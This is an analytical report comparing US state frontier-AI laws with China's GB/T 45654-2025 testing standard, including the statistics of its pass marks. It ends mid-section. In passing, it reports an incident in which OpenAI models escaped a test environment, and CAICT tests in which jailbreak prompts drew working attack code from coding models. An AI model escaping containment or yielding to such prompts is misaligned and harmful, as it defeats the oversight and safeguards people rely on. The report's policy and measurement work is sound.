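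| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Alternative schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer sets it | The regulator must agree | The regulator must agree |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
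| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### SB 1047 and the first outcome standard

Legislators in both California and New York first passed bills with an outcome standard. California's *SB 1047* would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. According to the official digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the bill would also have required annual outside audits from 2026.

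Under such a ban, a developer could have kept every promise in the vague framework described above and still broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. To decide what was "unreasonable", a court would presumably have had to weigh the likelihood and scale of the harm against the safeguards the developer could have used.

The state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. He said this focus could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

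These objections do not explain very well the changes the legislature made in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. He had criticized the vetoed bill's focus on large developers, but SB 53 also covers only models above a computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. The legislature did drop the "unreasonable risk" ban, which the veto message never discusses.

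Industry opposition may explain more. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers and reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told the broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to commit the harms it covered, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that the question was whether AI should make this easier. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, says that most of the safeguards the bill required amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of much of the bill and nearly all of SB 53, but it omits the provision that would have mattered most to a developer with a dangerous model ready for release.

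### The expert report between the two Californian bills

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a new law. The group published its conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group prioritized public transparency, including about risk assessments made before release, and called for third-party risk assessments.

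SB 53 fully adopts only the first of these recommendations. A developer must describe how it uses third parties and report the extent of their involvement, but it does not have to let them test anything in particular. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

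One argument for this approach is that governments knew little about what developers were testing, and published results could help later legislators write better rules. But a disclosure law does little about a dangerous model released in the meantime.

### How New York dropped its release ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, which banned releases that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill's text, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025), defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must involve certain weapons or criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention.

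Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, explained the ban in TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025): if a developer's testing shows an unreasonable risk, it can't release the model. The bill's text was stricter because it banned any release that would create such a risk, whatever the developer's tests had found. A company could therefore have broken the law after running weak tests that found nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) labels the ban "strict liability". The label is accurate in that the ban required no bad intent, but the word "unreasonable" would still have let a developer argue that it had taken sensible precautions.

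The first act also had firmer rules on testing. Developers had to describe their test procedure in detail, including how they checked whether someone could misuse or modify the model. They had to record tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The amended law has no equivalent requirements. Losing them may matter as much to an assessor as losing the ban, because an assessor can't tell from a summary of results whether somebody else would get the same score.

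Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

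The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. It also removed the attorney general's express power to seek a court order against a violation. Cooley adds that the amendment dropped an audit requirement, but the act passed in June 2025 had none. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says legislators had already removed audits from an earlier draft.

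The first act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counting from 19 December, that would be 19 March 2026, so on a literal reading the ban was in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment.

### Was the ban workable?

Companies had a reasonable complaint about predictability. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance, an industry group, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and that advanced models would not be offered in New York. Because there was no agreed way to convert test scores into a probability of disaster, a developer could not have been sure before release that a court would find its model's risk reasonable. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California because it gave companies operating in several states clearer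 expectations.

The first act already addressed part of the complaint about foresight. If another person used a model to cause harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and reasonable measures could have prevented it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended law lacks this language. The amended law defines the relevant harm more broadly than the first act did but requires developers to do less about it.

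The amended law only partly answers Hochul's objection about specificity. It is more specific about which topics a developer must write about, but it sets no standard for how safe the model must be.

The ban would have been mainly useful in clear cases, and hard to enforce in borderline ones, where experts disagree about what a score means. If a company had released a model without safeguards after its own tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a prosecutor could have argued, without a pass mark, that the risk was unreasonable. Under the present laws, the prosecutor would first have to find a promise in the company's framework that the company had broken.

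Bores told City & State New York that the compromise proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### What Illinois auditors will judge

Illinois went further than either state on verification. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The bill requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests this could begin a move from disclosure to third-party verification.

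To keep the auditor independent, the Illinois General Assembly barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and barred fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

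Section 10(d) requires auditors to judge compliance, but it does not expressly require them to judge whether the framework is good enough, for example whether a threshold is too high or a safeguard too weak. They audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include following the framework and covering all ten topics in it. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations and recommends ways to improve compliance. The auditor also assesses internal controls in detail, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority.

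The audit can address adequacy in one indirect way. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also in Section 10, so the audit covers it. If a developer announces that its model poses little risk and its own results do not support that, an auditor could report a deviation. If a developer makes few claims about its model's safety, the auditor has little to check under this ban.

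Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as the act's most significant departure from the other two laws. The audit should make it much harder for a company to skip a promised test unnoticed. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general evidence of one. The audit does not remove the advantage of vague promises, and may increase it. An auditor can check whether a company released a model above 45 percent, but if the company promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor can do little more than confirm that someone considered the matter.

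## Meeting the Chinese standard: question banks, samples and pass marks

Unlike an auditor in Illinois, someone testing a chatbot against China's GB/T 45654-2025 can count questions, bad answers and refusals, and compare the totals with pass marks that the provider did not choose. The provider can do most of this work itself, starting with the training data.

### Checking the training data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, data supplier or open-source dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must sample again after collecting, and may not train on the data if the share exceeds 5 percent. Illegal and unhealthy information is a category from Chinese rules on online content, and here it mainly means content with any of 29 of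 the standard's 31 risks.

The standard does not set a size for these samples. A provider that checked 20 pages of a website and found one bad page would be at the 5 percent limit but not over it, so it could collect the rest.

Data from an accepted source can still contain a fair amount of banned material, and the provider must filter all of it before training. An appendix describes how to test the result. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software then checks at least 10 percent of the data with keywords or classifiers (models that sort content into categories), and the pass mark is 98 percent. The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries.

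### Building the main question bank

The standard contains no test questions, so the provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 prompts. The bank must cover all 31 risks, every type of output and every language the service supports. The State Administration for Market Regulation sorts the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
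|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power or separatism; promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or violence; spreading false and harmful information | 8 × 50 = 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 9 × 50 = 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 5 × 20 = 100 |
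| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, using their likeness without permission, defamation, invading privacy | 7 × 20 = 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that does not help the user | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The provider can assign the other 870 questions to any of the risks. The tester later draws a random sample from the whole bank, so this choice affects how much each risk counts toward the score. If all 870 covered discrimination, discrimination questions would make up 66 percent of the bank and about the same share of the score.

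Some risks are hard to write questions for. Each of the first four groups ends with a catch-all, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which also needs 50 questions. The last group is meant for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. But the definition of the qualified rate refers to all 31 risks, so someone testing a general chatbot has to decide whether a merely useless answer counts as a failure.

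The provider also has to write down how its testers will recognise each risk in an answer. This is probably the hardest part, because the standard names the risks but does not define them or give examples. One company's testers might decide that a critical remark about economic policy "harms the national image" while another's accept it, and the two companies would then get different scores from identical answers.

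### Building the two refusal banks

A model that refused every question would produce very little harmful content, so the standard also requires the provider to test what the model refuses, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each.

The first bank contains questions the model should refuse. It must cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each. A request for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the government would belong here.

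The second bank contains questions the model should answer, many of them on subjects close to the forbidden ones. It needs at least 20 questions on each of 13 topics: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, and gender, age, occupation and health. A question about how the National People's Congress works would fit here. Together, the two banks test whether a model can discuss a sensitive subject without producing banned content or refusing to answer.

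Specialised models get an exception. The provider of a tax assistant, for example, can leave questions about Chinese customs and geography out of the second bank, but must then add them to the first, so the assistant is expected to refuse them.

### Drawing the samples and scoring the answers

Once the question banks are ready (they are updated at least monthly), the tester draws random samples from them and puts the questions to the model. The tester does this twice for the main bank, once with people judging the answers and once with software.

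| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Main bank, judged by people | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90 percent |
| Main bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90 percent |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refusal rate of at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refusal rate of at most 5 percent |

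Suppose people find a listed risk in 62 of 1,000 answers and software flags 97 of another 1,000. The qualified rates are 93.8 and 90.3 percent, and both pass. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent, which also passes. But it fails on the 300 questions it should answer, because it refuses 18 of them, or 6 percent, which is three more than the standard allows.

This model does not comply with the appendix's item on output safety, because the item requires every expected result to be met. Good scores on harmful content can't make up for excessive caution. The item also requires written rules on output safety, technical measures to improve accuracy, and correct labels on generated images and videos, so a company with perfect scores could still fail because it lacks a required document.

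### Testing the model without its filters

The 90 percent threshold applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. An output filter would therefore not help a Chinese provider meet the threshold, although it helped the developer in the worked example for the EU Code. If only 85 percent of the model's raw answers are clean, the provider has to improve the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it.

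Entering the questions in the public app may not test the model itself, because a filter could remove bad answers before they reach the screen. The tester needs access to the model behind the filters, and an assessor reading the report should look for a record of that access.

The definition is less clear about input filters. The standard requires providers to screen what users type, and if this screening blocks a question before it reaches the model, there is no raw output to score. The safest reading is probably that the tester should switch off both input and output filters.

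### Document checks in the rest of the assessment

The appendix divides the assessment into 22 items. The assessor calculates a share of clean content and compares it with a pass mark in only two of them, the items on filtered training data and on model output. For the 5 percent limit on data sources, the assessor looks at at least 10 percent of the provider's own records and checks that the provider rejected the sources it should have.

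Most of the other work is reading documents, looking at the service and talking to staff. The assessor checks that the provider trained the people who label its data, interviews the person in charge of intellectual property and confirms that the complaints channel works. The standard gives four clicks from the main screen as an example of an acceptable distance to the option that lets users keep their inputs out of training. Some checks are quite demanding. If a provider collected training data itself, the assessor draws at least 1,000 items and looks for a collection record for each.

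GB/T 45654-2025 is mostly a process mandate with a few pass-fail criteria. A company preparing for an assessment can expect to spend much of its time on records, even though the 90 percent pass mark gets most of the attention. Assessment is simpler than under the EU Code because the assessor marks each item compliant or non-compliant, usually by checking whether a rule, record or mechanism exists.

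### The legal force of each figure

The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended national standard. Within it, the figures do not all have the same status:

| Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Limit of 5 percent on illegal and unhealthy content in a data source | Main text, as a requirement |
| Qualified rate of at least 90 percent for model output | Main text, as a requirement |
| List of 31 risks | Appendix A, "for reference" |
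| Sizes of the question banks and samples | Appendix B, "for reference" |
| Refusal rates of 95 and 5 percent | Appendix B, "for reference" |
| Pass marks of 96 and 98 percent for filtered training data | Appendix B, "for reference" |

The main text covers refusals but gives no numbers. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Read literally, this is stricter than the appendix, which tolerates some wrongful refusals and some failures to refuse.

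The 90 percent pass mark is in the binding text, but the figure of 2,000 questions for the test bank is only for reference. A provider could therefore argue that it had met the requirement with a bank of 1,500. That argument would be risky, because a note beside the pass mark refers readers to the appendix for the test method. A drafter who wants a pass mark to mean the same thing for every company should put the method in the binding text too.

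The standard is recommended, so "shall" describes what a provider must do to conform to it, and missing the 90 percent threshold does not in itself breach a statute. But according to China Briefing, a business publication, regulators often use such standards as the benchmark for compliance with binding rules. Those rules include the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023.

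### From the 2023 draft to the 2025 standard

The pass marks are older than the standard. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 first published them in October 2023, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). It finalised that text in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A draft national standard followed in May 2024 and the final version in April 2025.

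| Text | Where the 90 percent stood | Where the refusal rates stood | Output samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2023 | Main text | Main text | Three |
| TC260-003, February 2024 | Main text | Main text | Three |
| Draft national standard, May 2024 | Appendix, "for reference" | Appendix, "for reference" | Three |
| GB/T 45654-2025, in force 1 November 2025 | Main text | Appendix, "for reference" | Two |

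All four texts use the same 90, 95 and 5 percent thresholds and the same minimum sizes for the question banks, but the legal status of these figures changed. The State Administration for Market Regulation moved all the output and refusal figures to a reference appendix in its 2024 draft, then returned only the 90 percent figure to the main text. This probably gives regulators and companies more room to argue about refusals than about harmful content.

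The earlier texts called for separate samples of 1,000 for human review, keyword searches and classifiers. The final standard combines the two automated methods in one sample, which slightly reduces the work. It also adds a requirement that the question banks cover every language the service supports, so a provider can no longer test a bilingual chatbot only in Chinese.

Other rules came to rely less on numbers. The 2023 draft put any data source above 5 percent on a blacklist, while TC260-003 and the later texts prohibit using such a source. Under TC260-003, providers were to act against a user, for example by suspending the service, after three banned inputs in a row or five in a day. The national standard lets providers set the number.

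Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, alongside universities and government institutes. Companies that have to meet the pass mark therefore had a say in setting it, which may be one reason it didn't rise between 2023 and 2025 although models improved a great deal.

### How filing gives the numbers practical force

Digital Policy Alert explains that the Interim Measures require providers to file a generative AI service through the local cyberspace authorities if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Fangda Partners lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company also files its algorithms with the central regulator.

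Under TC260-003, providers must carry out a safety assessment when they file and submit the report. For each provision, the report must state, with evidence, whether the service conforms, does not conform or falls outside the provision. A provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part all sign the report. One person can fill two of these roles but has to say so.

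A provider that fails a provision can show that a different measure achieves the same safety effect, or describe what it has done so far and how it plans to meet the requirement. The overall conclusion is then that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not specify whether the authorities will accept a filing with that conclusion, so a model that scores below 90 percent is not automatically rejected.

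The national standard mentions its use in filing but does not repeat these reporting rules. A company preparing to file should probably use the 2025 standard for its tests, consult TC260-003 for the report's format, and ask its local authority which version it expects.

Companies can also hire outside firms to help with filing and assessment, at prices that China Briefing reports as 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) per filing. The lowest prices can't cover much expert time beyond reading 1,000 answers and checking the records, so some of these assessments are presumably quite routine.

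In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safeguards, contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components.

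China had 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call an already filed model, for example through a programming interface, had registered separately with local offices. Live applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

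The regulator's notice counts only completed filings, not applications that the authorities refused or sent back, and there does not appear to be a public figure for those elsewhere. A low number of refusals would also be hard to interpret, since a company that missed a pass mark could retrain its model and test again before it applied.

This makes it hard to know how strictly the authorities apply the 90 percent threshold. The CSET editors who published a translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text doubt whether its stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

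### Chinese work on dangerous capabilities

TC260-003 contained a short passage on the kind of danger covered by the EU Code and the US state laws. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this. The May 2024 draft dropped the passage, and the final standard also omits it. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* describes the final national standards as focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

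A request for malware could still count under the catch-all category for content that other laws prohibit. But a provider needs only 50 questions for that whole category, and none of them has to be about malware.

Chinese authorities have continued to write about severe risks in guidance. TC260's yearly *AI Safety Governance Framework* is a general guide, not a developer's own framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the 2025 edition warned of a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

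TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition, on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Its preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself and might develop in ways that people can't foresee or control. Its appendices cover the grading of risks and the management of AI agents. The framework does not by itself oblige developers to test for anything. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained that it is not mandatory, though regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

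A draft national standard from July 2026 comes closer to the risk tiers in the EU Code. It sorts AI applications into five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", by the likelihood and severity of harm. The standard itself would define the levels. China Briefing describes the draft as a method for classifying applications by their setting, task and degree of autonomy, not a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. The committee is accepting comments until September 2027.

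TC260 is planning more standards. The chair of its new working group on AI safety, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). In May 2026 the group discussed 16 proposed national standards (Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026). A TC260 report on agents proposes eight new standards, including one on security testing. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also gives some attention to limiting agents' autonomy.

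As of December 2026, no Chinese standard or public draft from the past two years appears to set a pass mark for testing models for weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. China also does not appear to require developers to write and follow their own frameworks for these risks, unlike California, New York and Illinois. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

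Such tests take place in China despite the lack of a rule. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A drafter could turn these measurements into a pass mark, but GB/T 45654-2025 attaches no consequence to them.

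CAICT's report also gives some support to the idea that China and the West test differently because they worry about different harms. It found that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered it very serious but unlikely in the near term. Incidents in 2026, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment, make that ranking harder to defend.

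The standard's omissions may matter more in China than they would elsewhere. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the country's main AI conference, says that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Such developers have little reason to test whether their models could help with weapons until a rule requires it. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from autumn 2026 suggest some exceptions, mentioning a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and curbs on cyber offence by Kimi, another Chinese developer's model line.

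## What a pass mark shows: the arithmetic of 90 percent

A model meets the output threshold in China's standard if at least 900 of 1,000 sampled answers contain none of the 31 listed risks. A different draw of 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different score, so whether a model passes depends partly on luck.

### The test as a sample

Suppose a model would give clean answers to 89 percent of all the questions a tester might ask. Nobody can observe this true rate directly. A test of 1,000 questions works like 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 89 percent of the time. The average result is 890 heads, but 900 would not be very surprising.

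Statisticians call this the binomial model. If p is the true rate and the answers are independent of each other, the probability of exactly k clean answers to n questions is

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The chance of passing is the sum of P(k) for k from 900 to 1,000. The score typically differs from its average by about √(n × p × (1 − p)). For the 89 percent model, this is about 10 answers, or 1 percentage point.

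The table's last column gives the chance of passing both the human and the automated test, assuming their samples are independent and neither the people nor the software makes mistakes.

| True rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 88 percent | 3 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 89 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 53 percent | 28 percent |
| 91 percent | 88 percent | 77 percent |
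| 92 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent |

One test separates a model with a true score of 88 percent from one with a true score of 92 percent very well, but it is unreliable for models within a percentage point of the 90 percent pass mark. A model whose true score is exactly 90 percent is nearly as likely to fail as to pass.

Repeated attempts make a model that is slightly too weak more likely to pass. If a company tests the 89 percent model five times with fresh samples and reports the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵, or about 60 percent. If the model has to pass on both samples in the same attempt, the chance is only about 13 percent. The test method does not mention repeat attempts, so an assessor should ask how many there were.

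The refusal tests are noisier because they use only 300 questions. With a pass mark of 95 percent, a model that refuses on average 93 percent of the questions it should refuse still passes about one time in ten.

### Reading a score near the mark

An assessor usually has the score and wants to know the true rate. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares several formulas for such intervals. For a score of 264 out of 300, the simplest formula gives 84.3 to 91.7 percent, and the more reliable Wilson formula gives 83.8 to 91.2 percent. The formula matters much less here than the number of questions.

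For a score of exactly 900 out of 1,000, the Wilson range is about 88.0 to 91.7 percent. An assessor would need a score of 916 to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 90 percent.

The State Administration for Market Regulation defines the qualified rate as a proportion of "sampled content". It does not require confidence that the model's true rate is at least 90 percent, so a model with a true rate of 89 percent passes if it scores 901 out of 1,000. A drafter could require 916 to exclude lucky passes, but a model with a true rate of 91 percent would then fail nearly three times out of four.

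A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. With 10,000 questions and a pass mark of 9,000, the 89 percent model would pass less than one time in a thousand. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends weighing statistical power against cost when choosing the number of questions. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Extra questions add little cost when scoring is automated, but they add more in the human test, where someone has to read the answers.

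### Drawing from a fixed bank

The coin model assumes an unlimited supply of questions, but a provider can draw its sample from a bank of only 2,000. If each question always gets the same kind of answer, the spread of scores is multiplied by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the size of the bank and n is the size of the sample. For 1,000 questions out of 2,000, this factor is √(1,000 / 1,999), or 0.71. A model that gives clean answers to 89 percent of the bank then passes a single test about 9 percent of the time instead of 17 percent, and its chance of passing at least once in five tries falls from 60 percent to about 37 percent. Asking all 2,000 questions would remove this source of luck.

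The real reduction is smaller, because models don't always answer a question the same way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models sometimes failed on a fixed prompt with fixed settings. The failure rate was about 5.5 percent even at temperature 0, the setting that allows the least randomness. Drawing half the bank reduces the variation between questions but not the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

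The narrower spread also applies only to the question bank. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarizes guidance from February 2026 and distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider range of similar questions). One model can clearly outscore another on the fixed set while the evidence is too weak to say which would do better on new questions.

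Treating performance on a fixed set of questions as performance on new ones can lead to large errors. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites an example from tests of computer code in which evaluators ran each problem many times. A binomial interval based on the pooled runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. A provider that asks each of 100 questions ten times gets 1,000 answers, but it has much less evidence about new questions than a provider that asks 1,000 different ones.

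### What an average hides

Each of the 17 risks in the standard's first two groups can make up as little as 2.5 percent of a bank of 2,000 questions, or about 25 of the 1,000 sampled. A model that gives bad answers to every question on three such risks and clean answers to everything else makes about 75 errors, scores about 92.5 percent, and almost certainly passes. If it also gives bad answers to every question on a fourth, its average score is exactly 90 percent and it passes about half the time.

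The refusal test gives some protection against this for the first two groups. At the minimum sizes, each risk supplies about 12 of the 300 questions the model should refuse, and the model may answer up to 15 of the 300. A model that never refuses questions on one risk will therefore usually pass if it makes no other mistakes, but a model that never refuses questions on two risks will almost always fail.

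The other 14 risks have no such second check, and each requires only 20 questions. The seven violations of other people's rights can together make up as few as about 70 of the sampled questions. A model could fail all 70 and still score about 93 percent.

Real results also vary between categories, though usually by less. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, had an overall risk rate of 9.02 percent in tests of AI that controls physical equipment, which would just meet a 90 percent pass mark. But the rate was 3.43 percent for planning safe paths and below 5 percent in two other categories, so it must have been well above 9 percent in at least one other category.

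### Diluting the bank

Suppose a provider adds 870 easy questions to the 1,130 that the quotas require, and the model answers all the easy ones cleanly. Let R be the number of required questions, N the size of the bank, m the pass mark and r the share of required questions with clean answers. The model reaches the mark on average if

(R × r + N − R) / N ≥ m

which rearranges to

r ≥ 1 − (1 − m) × N / R

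For a bank of 2,000, this gives 1 − 0.1 × 2,000 / 1,130, or about 82 percent. The easy questions have in effect lowered the pass mark for the required ones by 8 points. Enlarging the bank makes this worse:

| Size of bank | Clean answers needed on the required questions | Required questions in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,130 (below the standard's minimum) | 90 percent | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 82 percent | 565 |
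| 5,000 | 56 percent | 226 |
| 10,000 | 12 percent | 113 |
| 11,300 | 0 percent | 100 |

The standard sets a minimum size for a question bank but no maximum. The same formula applies to the bank of questions the model should refuse. Only 340 of those questions have to cover particular risks, so in a bank of 6,800 the model could answer all 340 and still refuse 95 percent overall by refusing the rest.

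An assessor has some grounds to object to padding. Under the appendix, the bank should be "representative", and the main text defines a safety risk test question bank as questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". A question that no model would answer badly does not fit that definition. However, the definition appears in the rules on training, so a provider could argue that it does not apply to the bank for the final test.

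### A mark for each risk

A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent easy questions about one risk from compensating for failures on another. A provider could still add easy questions about each risk, so the rule would also have to control how difficult the questions are or who writes them.

Applying the 90 percent mark to each risk in the present sample would reject nearly every good model, because a model would have to pass 31 separate tests. With 25 questions on each risk, it could make at most two errors per risk. A model with a true rate of 95 percent on every risk would manage this about 87 percent of the time for any one risk, but its chance of doing so for all 31 would be 0.87³¹, or between 1 and 2 percent.

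More questions and a lower minimum for each risk would solve most of this problem. Suppose the tester asks 100 questions about each risk and requires at least 80 clean answers on each, as well as 90 percent overall. A model with a true rate of 90 percent on every risk would meet all 31 minimums more than 97 percent of the time, although it would still have about an even chance of missing the overall mark. A model with a true rate of only 70 percent on one risk would fail that minimum about 98 percent of the time. The human test would need 3,100 answers instead of 1,000, but the extra work seems reasonable for knowing that the model has no completely unprotected area.

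### Scoring errors

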